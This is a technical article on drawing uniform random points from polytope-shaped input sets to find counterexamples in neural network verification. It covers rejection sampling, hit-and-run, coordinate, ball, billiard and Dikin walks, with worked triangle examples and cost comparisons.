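# Uniform sampling from polytopes to find counterexamples in neural network verification

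## The verification question, and inputs limited by linear constraints

Neural network verification is the task of deciding whether a trained network gives acceptable outputs on every input in a stated set. A common property to verify is that the output stays in a safe set for every input that satisfies certain linear inequalities. These inputs form a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle in two dimensions or a cube in three. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves such a property or returns an input that violates it, but this can take a very long time. A much faster test draws points uniformly at random from the polytope, runs the network on each, and checks for outputs outside the safe set.

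Tool builders already use this test as a first step. *PEREGRINN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) describes a complete verifier that draws uniform points from the input set with Volesti, a software library for sampling from polytopes, and stops immediately if any point produces an unsafe output. The test can refute a property but never prove one. Its value depends on how much of the polytope produces unsafe outputs and on whether one can draw the points uniformly, which is the harder part when there are more than a few inputs.

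### The formal problem

Let f be a network with n input numbers. The input set is the polytope P of all points x with Ax ≤ b, where the matrix A has m rows, one for each inequality. The unsafe set U holds the outputs that the property forbids. The verification question is then:

Is there a point x with Ax ≤ b and f(x) ∈ U?

Such a point is a counterexample, and the property holds exactly when there is none. Khedr and colleagues equivalently ask whether the set of all counterexamples is empty, and they also allow conditions that relate inputs to outputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, a study of how the computation needed for verification grows with network size, also requires P to be bounded and to have full dimension. Both requirements matter for sampling. An unbounded polytope has no uniform distribution. A polytope without full dimension, such as the points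 with x₁ + x₂ = 1, has no volume in the full input space, so a sampler has to solve the equation for one variable and sample the others.

A single counterexample disproves the property, and checking one requires evaluating m inequalities and running the network once. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the annual contest of verification tools. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, which enlarged the input set. The judges could in principle accept both one tool's proof of the original property and another tool's counterexample just outside P. In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on inputs and a discrepancy of 0.0001 on outputs. A sampler that works in rounded arithmetic should therefore test each point against Ax ≤ b again before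 reporting it.

Safe samples cannot prove that a property holds, because the points between them remain untested. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, spreads points over the input box, improves the most extreme ones by numerical optimisation, and can answer that a property holds when the range of outputs it reached does not overlap the unsafe set. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the tool's own description of these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

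The chance that sampling finds a counterexample depends on the violation fraction p, which is the volume of the counterexamples divided by the volume of P. Each uniform draw is a counterexample with probability p.

### A triangle to work with

Consider a network with two inputs x and y, where x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 1. The input set is a right triangle of area 0.5. The network has one neuron and outputs ReLU(x − y − 0.6), where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The property to verify is that the output is never positive.

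The counterexamples are the points of the triangle with x − y > 0.6. They form a smaller triangle with vertices (0.6, 0), (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2), which has base 0.4, height 0.2 and area 0.04. A uniform draw is therefore a counterexample with probability p = 0.04/0.5 = 0.08, or about one time in twelve.

In the same triangle, the violation fraction p can be tiny or even zero when a counterexample exists. With a threshold c between 0 and 1 in place of 0.6, the unsafe corner has base 1 − c and height (1 − c)/2, which gives p = (1 − c)²/2. At c = 0.99, p is 1 in 20,000, although the point (1, 0) still violates the property. If the threshold stays at 0.6 but the property forbids only outputs of 0.4 or more, (1, 0) is the only counterexample. Then p is zero, and uniform sampling will miss the counterexample with probability one, however long it runs.

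### Where polytopes come from

Many properties limit each input separately, so their input sets are boxes. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, give a typical example for a network that controls a car's cruising speed. The car's own speed lies between 0 and 50, the relative speed of the car in front between −50 and 50, and the distance between 0 and 150. The property requires the acceleration to stay within fixed limits.

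Boxes like this include combinations that make no physical sense. If relative speed is the front car's speed minus one's own, then an own speed of 10 and a relative speed of −50 mean that the front car is reversing at 40. Requiring own speed plus relative speed to be at least 0 removes these cases, which make up a quarter of the box, and leaves a polytope with a slanted side. A counterexample from the removed region would be formally valid but of no interest to anyone building the car.

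Questions about two inputs at once also give a region that is not a box. For example, checking that a network is monotone means comparing f(x) with f(x′) for pairs in which x′ is at least as large as x. Each sample is a pair (x, x′), and the condition x ≤ x′ cuts diagonally across the box of all pairs.

A second family of input polytopes comes from control theory. When a network steers a physical system, the states worth checking are often those of an invariant set, meaning a set that the system cannot leave once inside it. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* treats the case in which this set is a polytope and the next state is a linear function of the current state and the controller's output. The polytope is then both the input set and the set that must contain every next state. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via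 Differential Dynamic Logic*, likewise check a controller only inside an invariant set, which they take from an existing safety proof. For a car approaching another, this set relates speed to distance nonlinearly, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Teuber and colleagues point out that standard verifiers accept only linear constraints, so their method combines linear approximations with exact reasoning. Polytopes in control thus sometimes describe the invariant set exactly and sometimes approximate a curved one. In the second case, a counterexample near the polytope's boundary may lie outside the invariant set.

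Verifiers also create polytopes themselves, even when the user supplied a box. Most verifiers divide a hard problem into easier ones. If the tool halves the range of one input at a time, every piece is again a box, but this can work poorly. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives an example, a network of two hidden neurons that computes the larger of two inputs x and y, each between 0 and 1. The output never exceeds 1, but a standard method that carries linear bounds through the network proves only that it stays below 1.5, because the neuron ReLU(y − x) is active on part of the square and inactive on the rest. Halving the range of x repeatedly still leaves a piece next to x = 1 where the neuron is active on one part and inactive on another, and where the upper bound exceeds 1. A single cut along the line y = x separates the active region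 from the inactive one, and the method can then prove the bound of 1 on both halves. Each half is a right triangle, like the example above. On ACAS Xu, a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, the paper's method needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than a tool that divides one input at a time.

Other verifiers split the input region into pieces with slanted faces by fixing neurons as active or inactive. Fixing a first-layer neuron as active adds one linear inequality on the inputs (the weighted sum entering the neuron is at least 0), and fixing it as inactive adds the reverse. For a deeper neuron, the inequality is linear in the inputs only after the verifier has fixed the earlier neurons that feed it. Khedr and colleagues work layer by layer from the input. After d such decisions, a box defined by 2n inequalities becomes a polytope defined by 2n + d.

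Splitting also changes the violation fraction. In the triangle example, fixing the neuron as active leaves only the unsafe corner, where every interior point is a counterexample, and fixing it as inactive leaves a piece with none. Once every neuron is fixed, sampling is no longer needed. The network is then an affine function on the piece (a linear function plus a constant), and linear programming, a routine method for maximising a linear function under linear inequalities, can decide exactly whether the output stays within a limit. Sampling can help earlier, while many neurons are still open and there are too many pieces to list. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* proves that, for two network designs, the work of verification grows only polynomially with the number of neurons when the input dimension is fixed, but its algorithms are exponential in the number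 of inputs.

### Writing a polytope down: VNN-LIB 2.0

Most tools read their properties in a shared language called VNN-LIB. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced its second version on 14 December 2025; the paper that sets out its theory and the first competition to use it both followed in 2026. A query lists conditions on inputs and outputs, and a solver looks for an input that meets them all, so the query describes a counterexample and the answer "satisfiable" means that the property fails. In version 2.0 the triangle example comes out as follows, without the line that states the version:

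```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= (+ X[0] X[1]) 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 0.0))
```

The third condition makes the input set something other than a box. According to Ladner and colleagues, VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints. But Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), who developed the new version, write in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that its arithmetic operations are the same as before. The two statements probably conflict less than they seem to, because version 1.0 had no formal syntax and, as Roy and colleagues report, solvers implemented incompatible variants of it. A user could perhaps write a sum of inputs, but could not be sure that a given tool would read it. Version 2.0 has a grammar that includes sums and products of variables. It also lets one query refer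 to two copies of the same network, which the monotonicity question requires.

Competition practice supports the view that slanted constraints used to be a problem. One benchmark compares a controller for taxiing aircraft with a linear model of it, so the permitted output depends on the input. Its proposers cite the limits of VNN-LIB as their reason for adding connections that copy the inputs to the output layer, followed by a layer that computes the linear expressions. In the 2026 edition, all but four benchmarks still come in version 1.0 of the format as well as 2.0. The four that exist only in version 2.0 contain 200 of the 3,618 instances.

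A similar method can encode any polytope P in a format that only allows box constraints on the input. The input set becomes a box containing P, the network also outputs Ax − b, and an output counts as unsafe only if these extra values are all at most 0. The new query is logically equivalent to the original, but it is worse for sampling because points drawn from the box can fall outside P, where they cannot be counterexamples.

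### Why a box is easy and a polytope is not

Sampling each coordinate independently and uniformly between its two limits gives a uniform point in a box. This works in any dimension n and takes n random numbers. In the image-recognition tests of Khedr and colleagues, each of 784 pixels may change by at most 0.02 or 0.05, independently of the rest, so the allowed inputs form a box and no special sampler is necessary.

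In a general polytope, the limits on one coordinate depend on the others, so drawing the coordinates in turn, each uniformly within its limits, does not give uniformly distributed points. In the triangle, suppose we draw x uniformly between 0 and 1, and then y uniformly between 0 and 1 − x. The thin tip near x = 1 then receives as many points as an equally wide strip near x = 0, where the triangle is tall. Integration shows that 27.7% of these points land in the unsafe corner, compared with 4.3% if we draw y first and a true share of 8%. Either procedure may find a counterexample, and the first finds one faster than uniform sampling would, but only because the unsafe corner happens to be in the oversampled tip. Neither hit rate is a correct estimate of p. To correct the bias, we would have to draw x in proportion to the volume of the slice of P at that x, and exact volumes take a lot of computation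 in many dimensions.

Rejection sampling avoids the bias by drawing points uniformly from a box that encloses P, keeping those that satisfy Ax ≤ b, and discarding the rest. The kept points are exactly uniform on P and independent of each other. The average number of draws per kept point is the volume of the box divided by the volume of P, which is 2 for the triangle in its unit square.

That ratio grows rapidly with dimension. The n-dimensional version of the triangle is the simplex of points with all coordinates at least 0 and a sum of at most 1, and the tightest box around it with sides parallel to the axes is the unit cube. Replacing the coordinates with their running sums s₁ = x₁, s₂ = x₁ + x₂, and so on preserves volume and turns the simplex into the part of the cube where s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ. There are n! ways to order n numbers, and by symmetry each ordering occupies an equal part of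 the cube, so the simplex has 1/n! of the cube's volume.

| Inputs n | Draws from the cube per kept point (n!) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 120 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

At a million draws a second, one point takes about 3.6 seconds for ten inputs and about 77,000 years for twenty.

For the simplex, the derivation also gives an exact sampler that avoids rejection. It draws n numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, sorts them, and takes the first number and the successive gaps as coordinates. Other special structure can also make sampling easier. Suppose a query concerns pairs x and x′ of five inputs each, with every coordinate between 0 and 1 and |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ 0.05. Rejection from the ten-dimensional cube keeps about one draw in 113,000, but no constraint links one coordinate's pair to another's, so a program can draw the five pairs separately with little computation. The inequalities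 that a verifier accumulates after a few dozen cuts will rarely have such convenient structure.

### Random walks and mixing time

The general remedy is to replace independent draws with a random walk inside the polytope. A random walk, or Markov chain, is a sequence of points in which a fixed random rule produces each point from the one before. The walk starts in P and never leaves, so it wastes no draws on the part of a surrounding box that lies outside P.

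With a suitable rule for choosing steps, the distribution of the walk's position approaches the uniform distribution over P. Suppose the rule is symmetric, so that a step from u to v is as likely as a step from v to u. If many walkers are spread evenly over P and each takes a step, as many move from any region to any other as move back, so they stay evenly spread. If the rule can also carry a walker from any part of P to any other, and doesn't cycle with a fixed period, then walkers that all start at one point approach the same even spread. One such rule is hit-and-run, which picks a random line through the current point and then a random point on the part of that line inside P.

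A random walk takes time to approach the uniform distribution. Suppose a walk on the triangle starts at the top corner (0, 1) and moves at most 0.1 per step. The unsafe corner is 1.13 away, so the walk cannot reach it in the first eleven steps, whereas a uniform point has an 8% chance of being there. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the walk's distribution is within a stated distance of uniform. A common measure of distance is the largest gap, over all regions of P, between the probability that the walk is in the region and the region's share of the volume. At a distance of 0.01, the probability that the walk is in the unsafe corner is between 7% and 9%.

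The work needed to generate one nearly uniform point is therefore the mixing time multiplied by the work of a single step. Successive points of the walk also lie close together, so getting nearly independent samples requires many steps between the points that are kept.

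## How hit-and-run and related samplers draw a point

Hit-and-run needs only the inequalities Ax ≤ b and a starting point inside the polytope. At each step, it picks a random line through the current point and moves to a random point on the chord, the part of the line inside the polytope.

### One step of hit-and-run

Let aᵢ be the i-th row of A. The slack of inequality i at a point x is sᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢ·x, the amount the point has to spare before it breaks that inequality. All slacks are positive inside the polytope, and a slack of zero means that the point lies on the corresponding wall. One step from x goes as follows:

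1. Draw n independent numbers from the standard normal distribution and divide each by the length of the vector they form. This gives a direction d of length 1, and no direction is more likely than another.
2. For each inequality, compute tᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ·x)/(aᵢ·d), the signed distance along d at which the inequality becomes tight.
3. Let t_max be the smallest positive tᵢ, and t_min the negative tᵢ closest to zero.
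4. Draw t uniformly between t_min and t_max, and move to x + td.

If aᵢ·d is zero, the line runs parallel to that wall and the inequality sets no limit. Because the polytope is bounded, the other inequalities always limit the line on both sides. *Randomized Control in Performance Analysis and Empirical Asset Pricing* (Bachelard, Chalkis and colleagues, 2024) uses the same calculation to draw random investment portfolios that obey a fund's rules, which also define a polytope.

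In the triangle example, suppose the walk is at (0.2, 0.3) and draws the direction (0.6, 0.8). The three inequalities then give:

| Inequality | Slack | aᵢ·d | tᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −x ≤ 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.333 |
| −y ≤ 0 | 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.375 |
| x + y ≤ 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.357 |

Going backwards, the line leaves the triangle through the left side at t = −0.333, at the point (0, 0.033). It reaches y = 0 only at t = −0.375, which is outside the triangle. Going forwards, it leaves through the slanted side at t = 0.357, at the point (0.414, 0.586). If the random draw falls 90% of the way along this chord, t is −0.333 + 0.9 × 0.690 = 0.288 and the new point is (0.373, 0.530). The network's output there is 0, so the point is safe.

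One step is too few for a uniform sample. About 15% of the lines through (0.2, 0.3) cross the unsafe corner, and only part of each of those chords lies in it. Averaged over all directions, the first step has about a 2% chance of landing in the corner, compared with 8% for a uniform draw.

### Why the uniform distribution stays unchanged

If a point is uniformly distributed over the polytope, it is still uniformly distributed after a hit-and-run step. For any fixed direction d, the chords parallel to d fill the polytope without overlapping, and the step moves the point to a uniformly random place on its chord. The point was already uniformly distributed along that chord, so the move doesn't change its distribution. This is true for every d, so it is also true when d is chosen at random. *Spectral Gaps of Hit-and-Run and Coordinate Hit-and-Run* (Kook and Vempala, 2026) writes the step in this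 form, as an average along chords followed by an average over directions.

One can also check directly that the rule is reversible, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk*. The probability density of a step from u to v is

2 / (S · ℓ(u, v) · |u − v|ⁿ⁻¹),

where S is the surface area of the unit sphere in n dimensions and ℓ(u, v) is the length of the chord through both points. The power of the distance appears because a small region around v takes up a smaller share of all directions the farther it is from u. The chord length appears because the walk then picks one place along the whole chord, and the factor 2 because d and −d give the same line. Exchanging u and v changes none of these quantities, so the step back has the same density.

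The argument with the walkers holds whenever d is drawn independently of where the walk is or has been. Directions may therefore favour some axes over others, which is useful for thin polytopes. Artificial centering hit-and-run, a variant that biologists often use, breaks this condition because it takes its directions from points the walk visited earlier. *Uniform sampling of steady states in metabolic networks* (2013) compares it with ordinary hit-and-run on networks of chemical reactions in cells, where the possible reaction rates form a polytope. On a small network, the two sets of samples were consistent under a statistical test, but this does not prove that the methods agree on all polytopes.

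Kook and Vempala credit hit-and-run to Boneh and Golan, who proposed it in 1979, and to Smith, who proposed it independently in 1984. Many papers credit only Smith.

### Coordinate directions and the cost of a step

Most of the arithmetic in a step goes into computing the m products aᵢ·d, each of which takes n multiplications, so a step takes O(mn) operations. A move by td lowers the slack of inequality i by t(aᵢ·d), so the program can update the slacks from the products it has already computed.

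As the previous section showed, a box with n inputs that a verifier has cut k times has 2n + k inequalities. With 5 inputs and 30 cuts, a step takes about 40 × 5 = 200 multiplications. With 784 pixels as inputs and 50 cuts, a step takes 1,618 × 784, or about 1.27 million. Most of those are by zero, since a limit on one pixel has a single nonzero coefficient, and a program that skips them needs about 41,000.

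Coordinate hit-and-run reduces the computation per step by changing one randomly chosen input at a time. If the walk changes only input k, then aᵢ·d is the matrix entry Aᵢₖ, which the program can read without any multiplication. Finding the chord takes one division per inequality, and updating the slacks takes one multiplication and one subtraction per inequality. Each step therefore takes O(m) time, after an initial O(mn) computation of the slacks.

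For the triangle, the slacks at (0.2, 0.3) are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A step of length t along the first input uses the column (−1, 0, 1) of A, which limits t to between −0.2 and 0.5. A draw 90% of the way from the lower limit to the upper gives t = 0.43 and the new point (0.63, 0.3), where the slacks are 0.63, 0.3 and 0.07. Rounding errors build up in the stored slacks over a long run, so a program should recompute them from time to time.

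The argument with the walkers also applies to the coordinate version, because each step still redistributes points evenly along parallel chords. A single step can no longer reach every part of the polytope, but a few steps along different inputs can. Ge, Ma and Zhang (2014), in *A Fast and Practical Method to Estimate Volumes of Convex Polytopes*, cite proofs by Berbee and colleagues that both versions converge to the uniform distribution. Kook and Vempala trace the coordinate version to Turchin in 1971 and say it predates hit-and-run with random directions. It is a form of Gibbs sampling, which redraws one variable at a time while holding the others fixed.

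The n coordinate steps take about as many operations together as one step in a random direction, but the saving in running time can be smaller. Ge and colleagues measured a speedup of a little over two times in 10 to 40 dimensions.

### Finding a starting point

The walk has to begin strictly inside the polytope, and for a polytope with many slanted walls such a point may not be obvious. A common choice is the Chebyshev centre, the centre of the largest ball that fits inside. Within a ball of radius r around x, the point that comes closest to breaking inequality i is the one a distance r from x in the direction aᵢ. The whole ball therefore satisfies the inequality exactly when

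aᵢ·x + r‖aᵢ‖ ≤ bᵢ,

where ‖aᵢ‖ is the length of aᵢ. These conditions are linear in x and r, so a linear program that maximises r finds the centre. In the triangle, the largest circle has radius 1/(2 + √2), or about 0.293, and its centre is (0.293, 0.293).

The same linear program checks the polytope before sampling starts. If no x and r ≥ 0 satisfy the conditions, the polytope is empty, and the property holds on it because there is no input to violate it. This can happen when a verifier fixes a combination of active and inactive neurons that no input produces. If the largest r is 0, the polytope is flat in some direction, and the sampler first has to find the equality that makes it flat.

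Programs usually discard a set number of early points because their distribution is far from uniform. In a search for counterexamples, it still makes sense to run the network on these points, since they lie in the input set and any violation among them is real. They should not count towards an estimate of the violation fraction p.

### Removing equality constraints

Suppose a network takes three proportions that must add up to 1. The input set is a triangle in three-dimensional space. A random direction almost surely points out of the triangle's plane, so the chord is a single point and hit-and-run cannot move. Coordinate steps also fail, because after changing one proportion alone, the three no longer add up to 1.

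Solving the equation for x₃ removes the difficulty. The condition x₃ ≥ 0 becomes x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, so the walk can run on the triangle used throughout.

For a general system of equalities Bx = c, the program finds one solution x₀ and a matrix N whose columns span the directions v with Bv = 0. Every solution then has the form x = x₀ + Nw for some shorter vector w, and the inequalities become

(AN)w ≤ b − Ax₀.

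The walk runs on w, and the program maps each point back to x before passing it to the network. The map stretches all parts of the set equally, so uniform points w give uniform points x. Bachelard and colleagues choose columns of length 1 at right angles to each other, which also preserves distances and angles. *Geometric algorithms for sampling the flux space of metabolic networks* (2020) applies the same procedure to reaction rates, where the equalities require a cell to produce each substance as fast as it consumes it.

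Some equalities are written as pairs of inequalities. For example, a property that fixes one input at 0.3 may set both that input's lower and upper bounds to 0.3.

### Rounding a thin polytope

Hit-and-run moves slowly through a polytope that is much longer in one direction than in the others. In a rectangle 100 units long and 1 unit wide, half of all lines through a point near the middle have a chord of at most 1.41 units, because they soon hit the long sides. Only about 6% have a chord longer than 10 units, so most steps hardly change the walk's position along the rectangle's length.

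Occasional long chords help in two dimensions, but they soon become too rare as the dimension grows. In a ten-dimensional box with one side of length 100 and nine of length 1, a chord can be longer than 10 only if all nine components of d along the short sides are below 0.1 in absolute value. About one direction in 25 million meets this condition.

Rounding is a linear change of variables that makes the polytope about equally wide in all directions. For the rectangle, dividing the long coordinate by 100 gives a unit square. In general, the sampler substitutes x = c + Tz, where c is a fixed point and T is an invertible matrix, runs the walk on the polytope (AT)z ≤ b − Ac, and maps the points back. The change of variables multiplies every volume by the same factor, so uniform points stay uniform and the violation fraction stays the same.

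A common measure of a shape's thinness is the ratio R/r, where R is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the shape and r is the radius of the largest ball with the same centre that fits inside it. The ratio is about 100 for the rectangle and 1.41 for the square. Even a cube in n dimensions has a ratio of √n, so a shape with a ratio of about √n counts as well rounded.

When a polytope's long and short directions line up with the input axes, as in the rectangle, coordinate hit-and-run needs no rounding, because a single step can reach any position along the long side. Differences between units of measurement cause only this kind of thinness, and scaling each input to run from 0 to 1 removes it for the other walks.

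Thinness at an angle to the axes is harder to handle, and verification queries readily produce it. In the pair queries of the previous section, two inputs x and x′ each lie between 0 and 1 and may differ by at most 0.05. The allowed pairs form a narrow band along the diagonal of a square. A coordinate step can only redraw x within 0.05 of x′, or x′ within 0.05 of x. If these steps alternate, each moves the pair by about 0.029 along the axis. Because the moves go randomly up and down, covering a distance of 1 takes about (1/0.029)², or roughly 1,200, steps. With x + x′ and x − x′ as the variables, the band lies along an axis, and one step can cover nearly its whole length.

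If the thin directions are unknown, one way to find them is to estimate the covariance matrix Σ of the uniform distribution from sample points and change variables to z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − mean). The transformed distribution has mean zero and identity covariance, which is the definition of isotropic position. The variances of the rectangle are 833 and 0.083, so this step divides its sides by 28.9 and 0.289 and gives a square with side 3.46.

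Estimating Σ requires samples from the polytope, which is hard to sample, so the estimate is improved by repeated sampling and rounding. A crude sample shows roughly which directions are long, and rounding by that estimate makes the next sample better. According to Bachelard and colleagues, about log n rounds with about n uniform points each are enough, up to logarithmic factors. *Faster polytope rounding, sampling, and volume computation via a sublinear "Ball Walk"* (2019) describes another common method. The program starts with a ball inside the polytope, since a ball is already round, and then works with the intersection of the polytope and larger and larger balls, correcting the shape at each stage. *Geometric algorithms for sampling the flux space of metabolic networks* describes a method that also alternates between sampling and rounding, in phases.

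A second approach rounds the polytope without sampling, by using optimisation to find the largest-volume ellipsoid inside it and then changing variables to turn that ellipsoid into a ball. Bachelard and colleagues report that this guarantees a ratio R/r of order n, which is weaker than the √n of isotropic position. *Creation and analysis of biochemical constraint-based models* (2017) describes a widely used toolbox for metabolic networks whose default sampler combines this rounding with coordinate hit-and-run. Ge and colleagues use an ellipsoid method that needs less computation and stops once the polytope lies between balls of radius 1 and 2n. They point out that a stricter target makes the rounding take longer but reduces the number of points their volume estimate needs.

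A sampler can also leave the polytope unchanged and choose directions differently. *Statistical mechanics for metabolic networks during steady-state growth* (2017) draws each direction from an ellipsoid that matches the polytope's shape, so directions in which the polytope is long come up more often. This is equivalent to hit-and-run on the rounded polytope, since a direction u there corresponds to Tu in the original variables. *Uniform sampling of steady states in metabolic networks* puts the reduction in sampling time from ellipsoid-based directions at a factor of between 10⁷ and 10¹².

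The polytopes that describe cell metabolism are an extreme case because reaction rates are on very different scales, and few neural network input sets are likely to be as thin. But a verifier that cuts its input set into thousands of pieces needs a starting point for each piece, and perhaps a separate rounding. For a short walk, this preparation can take more computation than the walk.

### The ball walk and the billiard walk

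The ball walk proposes a point drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the current point. If the proposal satisfies Ax ≤ b, the walk moves there, and otherwise it stays where it is. For two points less than δ apart, the proposal density is the same in both directions, so the walk is reversible. The program has to record the current point again after each rejection, because recording only successful moves would produce too few points near the walls. Kook and Vempala credit this walk to 1990 work by Lovász.

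A program draws the proposal by taking a random direction, as in hit-and-run, and multiplying it by δu^(1/n), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. The exponent accounts for most of a ball's volume lying near its surface when n is large.

The radius δ is hard to choose because with a small one the walk takes many steps to cross the polytope, while with a large one most proposals fall outside. For example, a uniform random point in the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ is on average about 1/n from the nearest of the 2n walls. A step drawn from a ball of radius δ typically moves only about δ/√n in any fixed direction. Proposals therefore start to cross the nearest wall often once δ/√n exceeds 1/n, which means once δ exceeds 1/√n. Bachelard and colleagues give this order of magnitude for isotropic bodies and report 4r/√n as a practical setting, where r is the radius of the largest ball inside the polytope.

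No single radius for the ball walk suits every part of a polytope. At a corner of the n-dimensional cube, only 1/2ⁿ of a small ball centered there lies inside the cube, or about one part in a million for n = 20, so a walk that gets very close to a corner can stay there for a long time. Hit-and-run has no radius to set, and its steps become shorter near a corner instead of being rejected.

Checking a proposal takes O(mn) operations, as many as a hit-and-run step, though the program can stop at the first inequality that fails. *Faster polytope rounding, sampling, and volume computation via a sublinear "Ball Walk"* lowers this to about m on average for isotropic polytopes. Its method keeps a lower bound on the distance to each wall and checks an inequality only when the walk might have moved far enough to violate it. Bachelard and colleagues knew of no software that implements this method.

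Volesti, the library that Khedr and colleagues use in their verifier, also offers the billiard walk, which travels a random total distance in a random direction and bounces off the walls like a billiard ball. When the path hits a wall with unit normal vector s, the direction v becomes v − 2(v·s)s. In the triangle, a path from (0.2, 0.3) in direction (0.6, 0.8) hits the slanted side after 0.357 and continues in direction (−0.8, −0.6). If the total distance is 0.5, it stops at (0.3, 0.5). The same path run backwards is equally likely, so this rule is reversible as well. A path can bounce many times in a narrow corner, so the program sets a maximum number of bounces and stays at the old point if the path exceeds it. After some preparation, each further bounce takes only O(m) time, because the program can update stored products much as coordinate hit-and-run does.

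### The Dikin walk

The Dikin walk adapts the size and shape of each proposal to the nearby walls and does not need rounding. Kannan and Narayanan introduced it in 2009, building on Dikin's 1967 method for linear programming. *Beyond the d^2.5-mixing bound for Dikin walks on polytopes* (Kook, 2026) traces this history.

The walk starts from the logarithmic barrier, the function

F(x) = −log s₁ − log s₂ − … − log sₘ,

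which grows without limit as x approaches any wall. Its matrix of second derivatives is

H(x) = Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ / sᵢ².

This matrix gives a way of measuring a step v from x that takes the walls into account:

vᵀH(x)v = Σᵢ (aᵢ·v / sᵢ)².

Each term divides the step's movement towards or away from one wall by the current slack and squares the result, so the same step counts as longer when a wall is close. The Dikin ellipsoid at x contains all points x + v for which the sum is at most 1. No single fraction can then exceed 1 in size, so no step within the ellipsoid uses more than the available slack, and the ellipsoid lies inside the polytope.

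At (0.2, 0.3) in the triangle, H has diagonal entries 29 and 15.1 and off-diagonal entries 4. The ellipse extends 0.19 to the left and right, and the left wall is 0.2 away. It extends 0.26 up and down, and the bottom is 0.3 away. At (0.9, 0.05), close to the tip, the ellipse extends only 0.07 to the left and right and 0.05 up and down.

*The Mixing Time of the Dikin Walk in a Polytope* (2015) distinguishes two versions of the walk. Kannan and Narayanan drew the proposal uniformly from the ellipsoid, and Narayanan later used a normal distribution of the same shape. One step of the later version goes as follows:

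1. Draw a proposal z from the normal distribution with mean x and covariance (r²/n)H(x)⁻¹, where r is a fixed radius.
2. If z lies outside the polytope, stay at x.
3. Otherwise, move to z with the probability below, and stay at x if the move fails.

min{1, √(det H(z)/det H(x)) · exp(−(n/2r²) · (z − x)ᵀ(H(z) − H(x))(z − x))}

The acceptance test is needed because the proposals are not symmetric. A walk near the tip of the triangle has a small ellipse and proposes only nearby points, while a walk in the middle proposes points over a larger area. The expression after the 1 is the density of proposing x from z divided by the density of proposing z from x. Accepting with this probability makes walkers move from x to z as often as from z to x. *Fast MCMC Sampling Algorithms on Polytopes* (Chen, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2017) describes the test as a case of the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a general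 method for correcting asymmetric proposals.

From (0.2, 0.3) with r = 0.5, the walk accepts a short move to (0.25, 0.25) with probability 0.994, the product of the square root (0.954) and the exponential (1.042). It accepts a move down to (0.2, 0.1) with a probability of about two in a million, because the ellipse there is so flat that a proposal back would be extremely unlikely. The radius r therefore has to be small enough that H changes little over a typical step.

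Stretching or slanting the polytope does the same to the ellipsoids and leaves the acceptance probabilities unchanged. The walk therefore takes as many steps in a 100-by-1 rectangle as in a square. Its disadvantage is the amount of computation per step. The standard way to compute H is to add up m matrices with n² entries each, which takes O(mn²) operations. The table gives the values of these formulas for the two earlier examples, ignoring constant factors and without skipping zeros.

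| Sampler | Operations per step | 5 inputs, 40 inequalities | 784 inputs, 1,618 inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate hit-and-run | m | 40 | 1,618 |
| Hit-and-run, ball walk | mn | 200 | 1.27 million |
| Dikin walk, standard method | mn² | 1,000 | 995 million |

Kook cites a method that reduces the average Dikin step to roughly mn operations by reusing work from earlier steps. Even the standard method is fast with five inputs, but with hundreds it makes the Dikin walk hard to justify unless the polytope is so thin that hit-and-run fails and rounding is too slow.

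The Dikin walk also depends on which inequalities are used to describe the polytope. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a square whose four inequalities they repeat many times. Each repetition adds terms to H without changing the square. With 32 copies of each inequality, H is 32 times as large and the ellipse is narrower by a factor of √32, or about 5.7, so the walk takes much smaller steps. Nearly redundant inequalities have a similar effect. A verifier's pieces can contain many of both kinds, because later cuts often make earlier ones redundant. In hit-and-run, a redundant inequality only adds arithmetic to each step.

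One can remove exact redundancies before sampling by solving a linear program for each inequality to check whether the others imply it. Chen and colleagues instead give each inequality a weight in H that is small when other inequalities restrict the same direction. Their Vaidya walk computes the weights with a linear algebra formula, and their John walk computes them by solving an optimisation problem at every step. *On two proofs of d² mixing of weighted Dikin walks* (Chen and Kook, 2026) studies several such weightings. All of them use the same form of acceptance test as above, with the weighted matrix in place of H.

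## Proofs: how many steps the samplers need

Theorems on mixing time give an upper bound on the number of steps that holds for every polytope, and these bounds have fallen greatly. According to Kook and Vempala, the first polynomial-time algorithm for sampling convex bodies, which include polytopes, had a complexity of order n²³. In 2026, the bound for hit-and-run came close to n² steps for a rounded polytope and a good starting distribution. Most of the 2026 results below are preprints.

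### Warm starts

A walk needs fewer steps if its starting distribution is close to uniform. A starting distribution is M-warm if its density is at most M times the uniform density everywhere. For example, the largest circle inside the triangle has area 0.27, against 0.5 for the whole triangle, so a uniform point in the circle is a 1.86-warm start.

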